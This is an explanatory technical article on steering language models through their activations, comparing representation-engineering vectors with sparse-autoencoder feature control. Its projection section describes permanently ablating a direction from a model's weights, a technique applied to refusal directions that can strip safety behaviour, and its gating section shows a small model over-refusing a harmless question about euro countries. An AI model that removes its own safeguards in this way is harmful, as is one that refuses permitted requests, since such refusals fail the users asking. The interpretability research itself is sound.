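# Representation Control and Sparse-Autoencoder Feature Control: Causal Specificity and Retraining Cost

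## What are the two ways of controlling a model through its activations?

A language model produces text by passing lists of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers. Anyone with access to the model's internals can change what it writes by changing those numbers partway through a run, without touching its weights (the parameters fixed by training). Two families of methods for choosing the change have developed in parallel since 2023. Representation control starts with a chosen concept, such as honesty, and computes a direction for it from a few contrasting examples. Feature control trains a second, much simpler network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to produce a large dictionary of directions without choosing a concept in advance. A person then searches the dictionary for a useful entry and turns it up or down. Both methods change the activations in nearly the same way, but they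 differ in how much work it takes to find the direction and, on the usual account, in how many side effects the change has.

### Activations and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each vector then passes through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP, which works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes both parts as reading the running vector, computing something from it, and adding the result back in. This running vector, called the residual stream, is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. An activation is the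 vector at one layer for one token. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and as many as tens of thousands in large ones.

This additive design makes intervention easy. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, so a vector that a researcher adds at the middle layer reaches all the layers above, just as a layer's own output would. The design also means that one could rotate the whole space, rotate the weight matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. There is therefore no reason to expect a particular number in the list, such as the 731st, to stand for politeness. If the activation represents politeness at all, it more likely does so as a direction across many of the numbers.

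### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the proposal that many concepts do correspond, roughly, to directions. It is older than transformers: in early word vectors, taking "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a current formal version, in which an activation h is a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular directions of length one:

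h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Here b is a vector that does not depend on the input, each v is a direction, and each α is the amount of that direction present. Subtracting b from the activation and taking the dot product with a concept's direction gives an estimate of that concept's α.

One reason to expect something like this is that a layer consists mostly of linear operations, so a later layer can pick out a concept in a single step if the concept lies along a direction, and would need several steps otherwise. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) used a simplified mathematical model of next-token prediction to show that the training objective and gradient descent (the usual training algorithm) together favour linear representations. It also confirmed some of the theory's predictions in the language model LLaMA-2.

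*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) separates a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that some concepts are linear, from a strong form, that all of them are, and finds much better support for the weak one. Individual cases are hard to settle because the answer depends on which concepts one tries. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a dispute over a network trained on the board game Othello. The first investigators looked for "black has a piece here" and "white has a piece here", and the board seemed not to have a linear representation. Later work showed that the network tracked "the player to move has a piece here" and "the opponent has a piece here", and that those were linear. Any method where a person names the concept in advance runs the same risk of looking for the wrong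 one.

### Superposition

An activation with 4,000 dimensions has room for at most 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model surely has use for more concepts than that. But the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In superposition, a network uses these directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, and the directions overlap.

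*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced the effect in networks small enough to draw. The experimenters gave a network five features to store in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was active. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent four times in five), it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five at the corners of a pentagon.

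The pentagon shows how overlapping directions cause interference. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. So when one feature is fully present and the rest are absent, a dot product with either neighbour's direction gives about 0.31 instead of zero. A dot product with either of the two far corners gives about −0.81. These nonzero values are the interference. The toy network works despite it because a nonlinear step at the output sets negative values to zero, and because sparse features are rarely present together.

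An even smaller case, two sparse features sharing one dimension, shows how much that nonlinear step matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, whereas a readout with the nonlinear step recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer.

Because directions overlap, pushing an activation along one can also change what it represents along others. Suppose v is the direction for the concept one wants to change and u is the direction for something else, both of length one. Adding α times v to the activation changes its dot product with u by α times the overlap between them. With an overlap of 0.1 and an α of 10, the dot product changes by 1. Later layers may filter out small disturbances of this kind, since interference was also present during training,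 but a strong push can produce disturbances much larger than any that occurred then. Bartoszcze and colleagues also warn that intervening on one part of the space may change other representations, and that stacked interventions may amplify or cancel each other. Collateral effects, meaning any changes outside the target, are a risk for both approaches, since an SAE's directions come from the same crowded space.

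### The operation they share

Both approaches come down to one line:

h′ = h + αv

The activation is h, the direction is v, and α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes towards the concept and a negative one pushes away. In representation control, v is a steering vector. In feature control, v is the decoder direction of one SAE feature, which is the vector that feature contributes when the SAE reconstructs an activation. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes adding a scaled vector in this way as normal practice in SAE steering. For example, *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) multiplied one decoder column by a coefficient and added the result at every token of the prompt and the generated text. The equation does not determine α, and the study tried coefficients from 1 to 100 before settling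 on 10 and −10.

A common variant fixes the final amount of a concept instead of the amount added. If the activation contains 2 units of v and the target is 10, the intervention adds 8; if it already contains 10, the intervention adds nothing. Setting the target to zero removes the concept's component. This is the same equation with an α that varies from token to token. In feature control, this variant is called clamping, and the SAE's encoder supplies the current value. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

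The two methods differ mainly in where v comes from. Representation control gets it from a contrast set, which contains examples with and without the concept. The simplest way is to average the activations on each side and subtract. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, found that between 5 and 128 examples were typically enough. An SAE is trained on a very large number of unlabelled activations to reconstruct each one from only a few directions, without anyone specifying which concepts to find. It yields thousands or millions of directions at once, and someone has to work out afterwards what each one represents, usually from the passages of text on which it is active.

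### Three things people mean by "retraining"

Both approaches advertise that they avoid retraining, and the word covers three separate jobs.

Most forms of both approaches avoid updating the model's own weights, which is the most familiar method and the one fine-tuning uses. One exception within representation control is LoRRA, also proposed by Zou and colleagues, which trains a small adapter (a set of extra weight matrices) to reproduce the effect of a steering vector. The adapter can then be merged into the model, so that the control adds no computation at run time. The distinction between steering and changing weights is also less clear than it looks. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding a fixed vector to the activations in an MLP layer is equivalent to adding it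 to that layer's bias term, which is one of its weights. Most steering therefore avoids optimising the weights, but it may still be equivalent to changing them.

Only feature control needs a trained dictionary before it can start. The SAE learns this dictionary from the language model's activations while the model stays frozen. Templeton and colleagues judged that finding all the features in all the layers of their model, with the methods they had, would take much more compute than training the model had taken. Most users need far fewer features, and they can use a dictionary that somebody else has trained.

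A control may need refitting after the model changes. Each direction is specific to one model's activations at one layer, so it may no longer match the concept once a developer fine-tunes or replaces the model. With representation control, the developer can run the same contrast set through the new model and compute a new vector. With feature control, the whole dictionary, including its labels, may no longer be accurate, and the developer may need to train the SAE again. How far directions drift has to be measured, and a control that still works after an update needs no refitting.

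### Where the two programmes came from

Both methods took their present form in October 2023, and they approach the same problem from opposite directions. Zou and colleagues presented representation engineering as a "top-down" programme. They borrowed a distinction from neuroscience, between explaining thought by the wiring of individual neurons and explaining it by patterns of activity across whole populations, and chose the second approach. Their programme starts from a high-level concept, finds where it appears in the activations, and uses those findings to monitor and control the model. They credit earlier work on control, including that of Turner and colleagues, who had already steered models by adding the difference between the activations on a pair of prompts.

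The SAE programme took a bottom-up approach. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks component by component, and it began because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If superposition causes this, the right components are directions, which have to be recovered from the mixed activations. The team trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied most closely a dictionary of 4,096 features. Cunningham and colleagues independently reached similar results at about the same time. It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model until May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues showed that it did, with dictionaries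 of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet.

Control was a secondary aim in this second line of work. Templeton and colleagues steered mainly to check that their features had the effects their labels implied, and they say they had not rigorously compared features with other steering methods. The terms have since come to overlap, and Wehner and colleagues count SAEs as one branch of representation engineering, under unsupervised feature learning. For questions about precision and retraining, the older split is more useful because it separates methods by whether somebody chose the concept before computing the direction.

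### The trade-off people usually assume

The common view is that feature control is more precise than representation control but takes more compute. The argument for its precision is that a set of honest and dishonest answers will probably differ in tone, length and subject as well as honesty, and subtracting one group's average activation from the other's keeps all of those differences. An SAE has to represent each activation with a few features, which should push unrelated properties into separate ones.

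Some evidence supports this. *Scaling Monosemanticity* includes a few case studies that derive a direction from the difference between activations on the positive and negative examples used to find a feature. In most of them, steering with that direction failed to change the model's behaviour as expected, even where steering with the feature succeeded. But the contrast sets were very small, and Wehner and colleagues report that larger ones give better vectors, so the case studies did not test representation control at its best. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) isolates the effect of sparsity more carefully by comparing an SAE with an autoencoder that is identical except that it isn't trained to be sparse. Steering through the SAE reaches the target about as well and causes less drift in untargeted classes. This supports the reasoning behind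 SAEs but doesn't show whether an SAE is better than a steering vector, because the comparison was with another autoencoder and drift was measured as a distance between representations, not as a change in what the model wrote.

Other findings count against the assumption. Wehner and colleagues list precise control of single concepts among the advantages of representation engineering, which is hard to reconcile with calling it "coarse". On the SAE side, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that steering a feature whose decoder direction is in a crowded part of the dictionary also steers its neighbours. When those neighbours promote the same behaviour, in this case refusing a request, a smaller push is enough, but it no longer acts through one feature alone. Shi and colleagues cite a more basic problem, which is that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points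 scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts.

Which method takes less work depends partly on how many controls are needed. Templeton and colleagues argue that a dictionary is trained once and yields millions of directions, after which finding the right one takes a prompt or a few, while each new steering vector may need its own dataset. For a single control on a single model, the contrast set almost certainly takes less work. For hundreds of controls, or for concepts that nobody has thought to name yet, the dictionary could be more efficient, provided the model stays the same long enough for the dictionary's use to justify its training.

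## How does representation control find a direction and apply it?

To control one concept, a developer writes prompts that differ in that concept, runs them through the model, and records the activations at some layer. The developer then reduces those activations to a single vector and adds a multiple of it to the model's activations whenever the model generates text. The basic version requires only the model, the prompts and some arithmetic, but every step involves a choice that can spoil the result. Later versions replace some of those choices with training.

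### Writing the prompts

Zou and colleagues use two kinds of prompt. For a property the model can judge, such as the truthfulness of an answer, the prompt asks about it and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". For something the model does, such as lying, the prompt tells the model to do it or not to do it. To find a direction for honesty, they put the same statement after two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a dishonest person. The wording around the examples matters. When they tested whether activations showed which of two scenarios was more pleasant, giving only the scenarios, without the question, greatly reduced accuracy.

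Using the same statement on both sides of a pair helps keep its subject and length out of the vector. Wehner and colleagues recommend matched pairs for this reason. They also warn that the answers in multiple-choice prompts must be in random order, because otherwise the vector may pick up the letter "A" along with the concept. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) made 10,000 matched pairs by combining 100 instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or a compliant answer.

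### Choosing which activations to keep

Most of the activations from these prompts aren't useful for finding a direction. For concepts, Zou and colleagues by default keep only the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to complete the unfinished sentence. For behaviours, they keep the activations at every token of the response.

The choice of text and token from which to read activations makes a large difference. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied only this choice and kept the intervention the same. They counted an output as a success if it showed the target behaviour and was still readable. Averaged over three models, the success rate was 47.6% when they read the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour, before any answer. It was 19.8% when they averaged over the tokens of an answer that already showed the behaviour.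 Their explanation is that the activation just before an answer reflects what the model is about to do, while activations from a finished answer mostly reflect what it has already written.

The rule has exceptions. Averaging over the prompt and answer together reached 42.6%, and on Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three models, it did slightly better than using the last token of the prompt. To choose a layer, researchers usually compute a vector at each one and test which works best on a few held-out examples.

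### Difference in means

With n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, the difference in means is:

v = (1/n₊) Σ h⁺ − (1/n₋) Σ h⁻

Suppose activations had only two numbers and the contrast set had two pairs. The honest examples give (5, 4) and (7, 6), and their dishonest partners give (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (6, 5) and (2, 2), so their difference is v = (4, 3). Subtracting within each pair first gives (4, 1) and (4, 5), which also average to (4, 3). Pairing therefore doesn't change how v is calculated, and only helps make the two sides alike in everything except the concept.

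In this example, if the first number tracked honesty and the second tracked length, adding v would push the model towards longer answers as well as more honest ones.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the same calculation on a much larger scale. They prompted models with 27 to 70 billion parameters to play 275 roles, such as a jester or an oracle, and generated 1,200 responses for each. After discarding responses that did not fit the role, they averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average over roles from the average for the model's ordinary assistant behaviour. The resulting vector affects how readily the model takes on another character.

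### The reading vector

Zou and colleagues mostly used a different calculation, whose result they call a reading vector. They subtract the activations within each pair, scale each difference to length one, and take the first principal component, which is the direction along which the differences vary most:

dᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / ‖hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻‖

v = first principal component of the set {(−1)ⁱ dᵢ}

The factor (−1)ⁱ reverses the sign of every second difference. This is necessary because principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the mean. If every difference pointed from dishonest to honest, that step would remove the part they shared. With alternating signs, the shared part averages to roughly zero, so subtracting the mean leaves it nearly unchanged as the largest source of variation.

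In the example above, the two scaled differences are about (0.97, 0.24) and (0.62, 0.78). Flipping one of them makes the first principal component about (0.84, 0.54), close to the difference in means scaled to length one, (0.8, 0.6). Without the flip, the component is about (0.54, −0.84), nearly perpendicular to the difference in means.

This method is useful because it can find a direction without labels. If the pairs are random, some differences point towards the concept and others away from it, so the signs are already mixed. A few labelled examples then show which end of the direction represents the concept. When labels are available, the difference in means is usually the better choice. Wehner and colleagues report that it performed best in six of the seven papers that compared ways of calculating the vector. One reason they give is that the direction of greatest variation may not be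 the one that separates the two classes.

A direction that detects a concept well may be useless for controlling it. Zou and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to recognise high-utility scenarios, and its direction was the most accurate of those they compared. Adding or subtracting it had little or no effect on the model's output.

### Three ways to apply the vector

Zou and colleagues describe three operators, or ways of combining v with an activation h. The table shows the result of applying each to two activations, using v = (4, 3) from the example and a steering strength of 1. The first activation is on the honest side, since its dot product with v is 15, and the second is on the dishonest side, with a dot product of −5.

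| Operator | Formula | Result from (3, 1) | Result from (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | h′ = h + v | (7, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Sign-dependent addition | h′ = h + sign(h·v) v | (7, 4) | (−6, −2) |
| Projection | h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v | (0.6, −0.8) | (−1.2, 1.6) |

Addition moves both activations towards honesty. Sign-dependent addition increases the size of each activation's existing component along v, so the dishonest activation becomes more dishonest. Projection removes that component, so both results have a dot product of zero with v.

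Projection can test whether a model needs a direction, since removing one that matters should make the model worse at the task. The removal can also be made permanent. Wehner and colleagues describe how Arditi and colleagues replaced each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − vvᵀW, where v is the direction scaled to length one, so that these matrices could no longer write along v.

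### Choosing the strength

The length of v is a poor guide to how much of it to add. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, had to try a range of strengths for a difference-in-means refusal vector, and 0.3 worked best. The vectors they trained by gradient descent had a natural strength of 1 because training had already set their scale. Lu and colleagues express strength relative to the average length of the residual-stream activations at the chosen layer. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, set the strength by multiplying the largest activation they observed for a concept by one of 14 factors. They choose the best factor for each concept on half of the test instructions and report results on the other half.

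Using a fixed strength probably requires some search of this kind. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed difference-in-means steering in a simplified model and proved that, as α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens for the target concept peak at a larger α than the others, so over some range their probability is still rising while that of unrelated tokens is falling. Beyond that range, nearly all the probability goes to a few tokens and the text degrades.

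The position of the peak depends on the prompt, so a strength that suits one prompt may be too high for another. The proof assumes that each prompt contains tokens from only one concept, which is unrealistic, but experiments on eleven language models supported its predictions.

Strength can also vary during a response. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes schedules that hold it constant for the first few tokens and then drop it to zero, or let it decay gradually. According to Wehner and colleagues, steering at every token is generally more effective than steering only at the first, because the effect wears off, but it damages text quality more.

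### Computing a vector for each input

A reading vector is fixed before the model receives the user's question. Addition moved both activations in the table by (4, 3), although one was already on the honest side. A fixed vector also makes the same change to an answer about medicine as to an answer about a stolen gradebook, but honesty may require different changes.

Zou and colleagues' alternative is the contrast vector, which they compute afresh for every input x:

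v(x) = R(x⁺) − R(x⁻)

Here x⁺ is the input with an instruction such as "Give a truthful answer", x⁻ is the same input with the opposite instruction, and R is the activation at the chosen layer. The model processes both versions, and the difference between their activations steers the run that produces the answer. If the intervention covers several layers, a change at an early layer alters the activations at later ones, so contrast vectors computed in advance lose some of their effect. Zou and colleagues therefore apply the change at the earliest layer before computing the vector for the next, and continue in that order.

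The extra runs more than tripled the computation needed for each answer. But contrast vectors raised the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 35.9% to 54.0%, a record in 2023. With a fixed reading vector, accuracy reached only 42.4%. The models are long out of date, but the comparison is still good evidence that adapting the direction to the input can matter a great deal.

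### LoRRA: training an adapter to imitate the shift

LoRRA needs the extra runs only during training. Its low-rank adapter replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are matrices with far fewer entries than W. Training keeps the original weights frozen and adjusts B and A until the adapted model's ordinary activations resemble the steered ones.

For each training input x, the frozen model also processes the two contrasting versions x⁺ and x⁻. At each target layer l, their difference gives a contrast vector cₗ, which sets a target for the adapted model:

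cₗ = Rₗ(x⁺) − Rₗ(x⁻)

tₗ = Rₗ(x) + αcₗ + βrₗ

Loss = Σₗ ‖m (Rₗ^adapted(x) − tₗ)‖₂

The vector rₗ is an optional reading vector, and m is a mask that excludes the tokens before the response. The loss is the distance between the adapted model's activations and the activations that steering would have produced. In their honesty experiments, Zou and colleagues set α to 5 and β to 0, so the steering target used only contrast vectors. They used rank-8 adapters on the attention layers' query and value matrices, and trained for 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each.

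On TruthfulQA, the result fell between those of the reading vector and the contrast vector. Once the developer merges BA into W, the strength is no longer a separate setting. Keeping the adapter separate preserves that setting, which lets Lowet and Kurzeja scale their adapters up and down while the model is in use.

An adapter can learn to act much like a steering vector without being trained to imitate one. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined what adapters from ordinary fine-tuning added to the activations on 40 tokens, half from the training data and half from an unrelated passage. For almost every pair of tokens, the two additions lay along nearly the same line. The adapters had learned to add a single direction, in amounts that depended on the context.

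### ReFT-r1: learning the direction itself

Gradient descent can also find the vector directly. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction w of length one and uses it both to detect a concept and to produce it. It scores each token i of a passage as follows:

aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · w)

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. During training, the method averages the k highest scores in the passage and adds that much of w to every token:

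hᵢ′ = hᵢ + (1/k)(sum of the k highest scores) w

If five tokens score 0, 4, 0, 6 and 1, and k is 2, every token receives 5w. Training then minimises a loss with two parts:

Loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎, x) + λ Σ |aᵢ| over tokens outside the top k

The first part makes the example response y more probable while the intervention is active. The second penalises scores outside the top k, so that w responds mainly to a few relevant tokens. In this example, it penalises only the score of 1.

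After training, steering is again addition, h′ = h + αw, where the developer has to choose the strength α. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples for each concept. In their tests, a simpler method that trained only for the response, without a detection score, steered poorly. They suggest that ReFT-r1 may work better because it learns detection and steering together.

### Gates: steering only when a condition holds

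All the fixed vectors so far act on every prompt. With a refusal vector this is plainly a problem. Lee and colleagues show a small Qwen model refusing to name two countries that use the euro. A gate g(h) multiplies the strength by a number that depends on the current activation:

h′ = h + α g(h) v

Lee and colleagues' method, conditional activation steering (CAST), uses a gate that is either 0 or 1. The gate depends on a second vector, the condition vector c, which they compute from 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones. It opens if the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c passes a threshold θ. This similarity equals the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. A grid search chooses the layer, the threshold and whether the gate opens above or below it. Once the gate opens, the refusal vector acts on all later tokens. With this gate, the Qwen model still refused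 to write a story romanticising suicide and no longer refused the question about the euro, although its answer began with "The European Union", which is not a country.

Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues use to keep a model in its assistant role, builds the condition into the amount added. With v scaled to length one and a minimum level τ, it can take this form:

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·v) v

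The earlier direction, scaled to length one, is v = (0.8, 0.6). The activation (3, 1) has a component of 3 along v, and (−2, 1) has a component of −1. If τ is 2, the first activation stays the same and the second moves to (0.4, 2.8), where its component is 2.

A gate can also restrict which of the activation's coordinates change. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) steers a coordinate only if it reliably distinguishes the two sides of the contrast set and its current value is more typical of the unwanted side. In all eight combinations of model, task and existing gate tested, this restriction matched or improved the trade-off between removing the unwanted behaviour and preserving the model's other abilities. This result was not guaranteed, because models don't necessarily represent concepts in individual coordinates.

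Other methods learn the gate. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) keeps the steering vectors fixed and trains a small function at every layer to set their strength from the current activation. This removes the manual search for a layer and a strength, though the method still searches over a learning rate and a penalty weight. Lowet and Kurzeja learn the direction as well as the gate:

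h′ = h + α ReLU(w·h + b) v

Here w determines what the gate responds to, b sets its threshold, and v is what it adds. Both w and v were perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector for refusal, so training made behaviour safer in a different way. The formula pairs a direction that detects with one that writes. A basic SAE represents each feature the same way, but the gate's training fits a single pair for a chosen purpose.

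## How does a sparse autoencoder give control over one feature?

An SAE is a small two-layer network. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the activation. To control a feature, a developer either changes its value in the list or adds its decoder direction to the activation.

### The encoder and the decoder

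SAE papers usually write the activation as x instead of h. The two layers are:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f is the list of feature values and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training sets the weight matrices W_enc and W_dec and the bias vectors b_enc and b_dec. The function σ sets most values to zero, and the main versions of the SAE differ in how σ does this. Feature i has one row of W_enc and one column of W_dec. The dot product of the row with x measures how strongly the feature is present, and the column is the feature's decoder direction dᵢ. The reconstruction is the sum of the decoder directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, plus b_dec.

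Suppose each activation vector has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions and all biases are zero. For x = (5, 1), the encoder's dot products are 5, 1 and 3.8. Decoding all three values gives (7.28, 4.04), which is far too large because the directions overlap, so the sum counts some content more than once. Decoding only the first gives (5, 0), which is closer to x and uses only one feature.

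### Training for sparsity

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two parts:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second, S, is a penalty that grows as more features become active, and λ sets its weight. The two parts conflict because a dictionary of a given size usually reconstructs activations less accurately when it can use fewer features.

Templeton and colleagues used the ReLU function for σ and an L1 penalty for S, which is the sum of the feature values, each multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. This penalty is easy to train with, but it makes the active features too small. If a single feature with a direction of length one is present in amount a, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = a − λ/2. With λ = 2, a feature that should have the value 5 gets the value 4.

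ReLU causes a related problem. It lets every positive dot product through, including the small ones that appear when a feature is absent. Lowering the encoder's bias removes these false positives, but it lowers the correct values by the same amount. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, therefore gave each feature its own threshold θ:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

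Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The term ‖f‖₀ is the number of features with nonzero values, so the penalty no longer depends on how large those values are. With thresholds of 2, 2 and 4, the dot products 5, 1 and 3.8 in the example become 5, 0 and 0, which removes the false positives without shrinking the 5.

The threshold θ is hard to train because a tiny change in it normally leaves the set of active features for any one activation unchanged. The loss then stays the same, so it can't be used to decide which way to move θ. The average loss over many activations does change smoothly with θ, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate that change from the activations whose dot products fall within a narrow window around θ. The threshold settles roughly where a feature that only just passes it improves the reconstruction by λ, the penalty for one more active feature.

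Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty altogether. Their TopK version keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

With K = 1, the example again gives 5, 0 and 0. TopK uses the same number of features for every token, whether a comma or a technical term, while JumpReLU lets the number vary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) list this as one of JumpReLU's advantages in *Gemma Scope*, which presents a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

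### Width and L0

An SAE's width is the number of features in its dictionary, and its L0 is the average number active on one token. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs with widths of about 16,000 and 256,000 and target L0 values of 10 and 100. For the residual stream at four selected layers of each model, the widths range from 16,000 to a million and the L0 targets are 10, 50 and 150. In the widest and sparsest of these SAEs, about one feature in 100,000 is active on a typical token.

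McDougall and colleagues steer L0, the number of active features, towards a chosen target by penalising the squared difference between the two. They also penalise features that fire too often, and a strong version of this penalty eliminated every feature that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Such features are generally harder to explain. Raising L0 or the autoencoder's width improved the reconstruction but had little effect on how easily a language model could explain the features.

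An SAE's width, the number of features in its dictionary, can overstate how many features a developer can use. In the 34-million-feature dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 65% of features were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues kept the share to 7% in a 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trained dead features to reconstruct what the active features missed.

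### How features get labels

After training, a feature is identified only by its number in a list, such as 31,164,353 for the Golden Gate Bridge. Finding out what it responds to can take some investigation. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name in Python. It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on the misspelling in English prose. When they tried division by zero, it fired again, and they concluded that it represented a broad range of errors in code.

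Nobody can explain millions of features by hand, so researchers usually have a language model do it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they showed Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which the feature fired and how strongly, and asked for a short explanation. They estimated the cost at $200 per million features. To test an explanation, they used a separate prompt to ask a model to pick out new passages on which the feature fires, based on the explanation.

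The label depends on which passages the model is given. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the strongest examples are precise but often don't cover the weaker ones, while labels based on examples from the whole range can be too broad to be useful. Weak activations sometimes do respond to different things, as when the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. Some features also have too few examples to label. In one SAE with 131,000 features per layer, an average of 15% never fired in the 10-million-token sample.

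An alternative is to match features to data that people have already labelled. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they calculate the fraction of tokens on which a feature fires, and predict the tag if the fraction exceeds a cutoff. They score the predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted posts that have the tag) and recall (the share of tagged posts that were predicted). For "baseball", a feature that fires only on home runs would have high precision but low recall, while one that fires on all sports would have low precision but high recall. Because some tags are much more common than others, they adjust the score so that tags can be compared.

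Both methods describe when a feature fires, not what it does when a developer turns it up. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could respond reliably to something and have no function in the model. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives a less extreme case, a feature that fires on text about business competition but promotes words about war when turned up. The two topics are related, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", but a developer who had read only the activating passages would expect more talk of business. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs.

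A feature's label can also describe its effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues multiply a feature's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, then have a language model summarise the tokens whose scores rise or fall most. Another of their methods clamps the feature on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. Combining input and output evidence gave the best labels overall, and the output evidence helped to find inputs that activated features thought to be dead. *SAEExplainer* (2026) scores a label against both the inputs that activate the feature and the feature's effect on outputs. Jørgensen and Hansen instead discard features that score low on a measure of influence over the next token.

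### Adding the direction or clamping the value

The simpler intervention is ordinary vector steering with the decoder direction dᵢ, which is a column of W_dec. Only that column is needed at run time, so the developer doesn't have to load the encoder or the rest of the SAE.

Clamping uses the whole SAE. It encodes the activation, replaces the value of feature i with a chosen number c, decodes the edited list, and adds back the reconstruction error:

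e = x − x̂

x′ = W_dec f_c + b_dec + e

Here f_c is the edited list. In the example, JumpReLU gives x = (5, 1) the feature values (5, 0, 0). The reconstruction is (5, 0), so the error e is (0, 1).

| Intervention | Feature values | Decoded result | Result after adding e |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 0, 0) | (5, 0) | (5, 1) |
| Set feature 1 to 10 | (10, 0, 0) | (10, 0) | (10, 1) |
| Set feature 3 to 5 | (5, 0, 5) | (8, 4) | (8, 5) |
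| Set feature 3 to 0 | (5, 0, 0) | (5, 0) | (5, 1) |

The last row shows why e has to be added back. Feature 3 was already at zero, so setting it to zero should leave the activation unchanged. Without e, the activation would still change from (5, 1) to (5, 0) because the SAE reconstructs it imperfectly.

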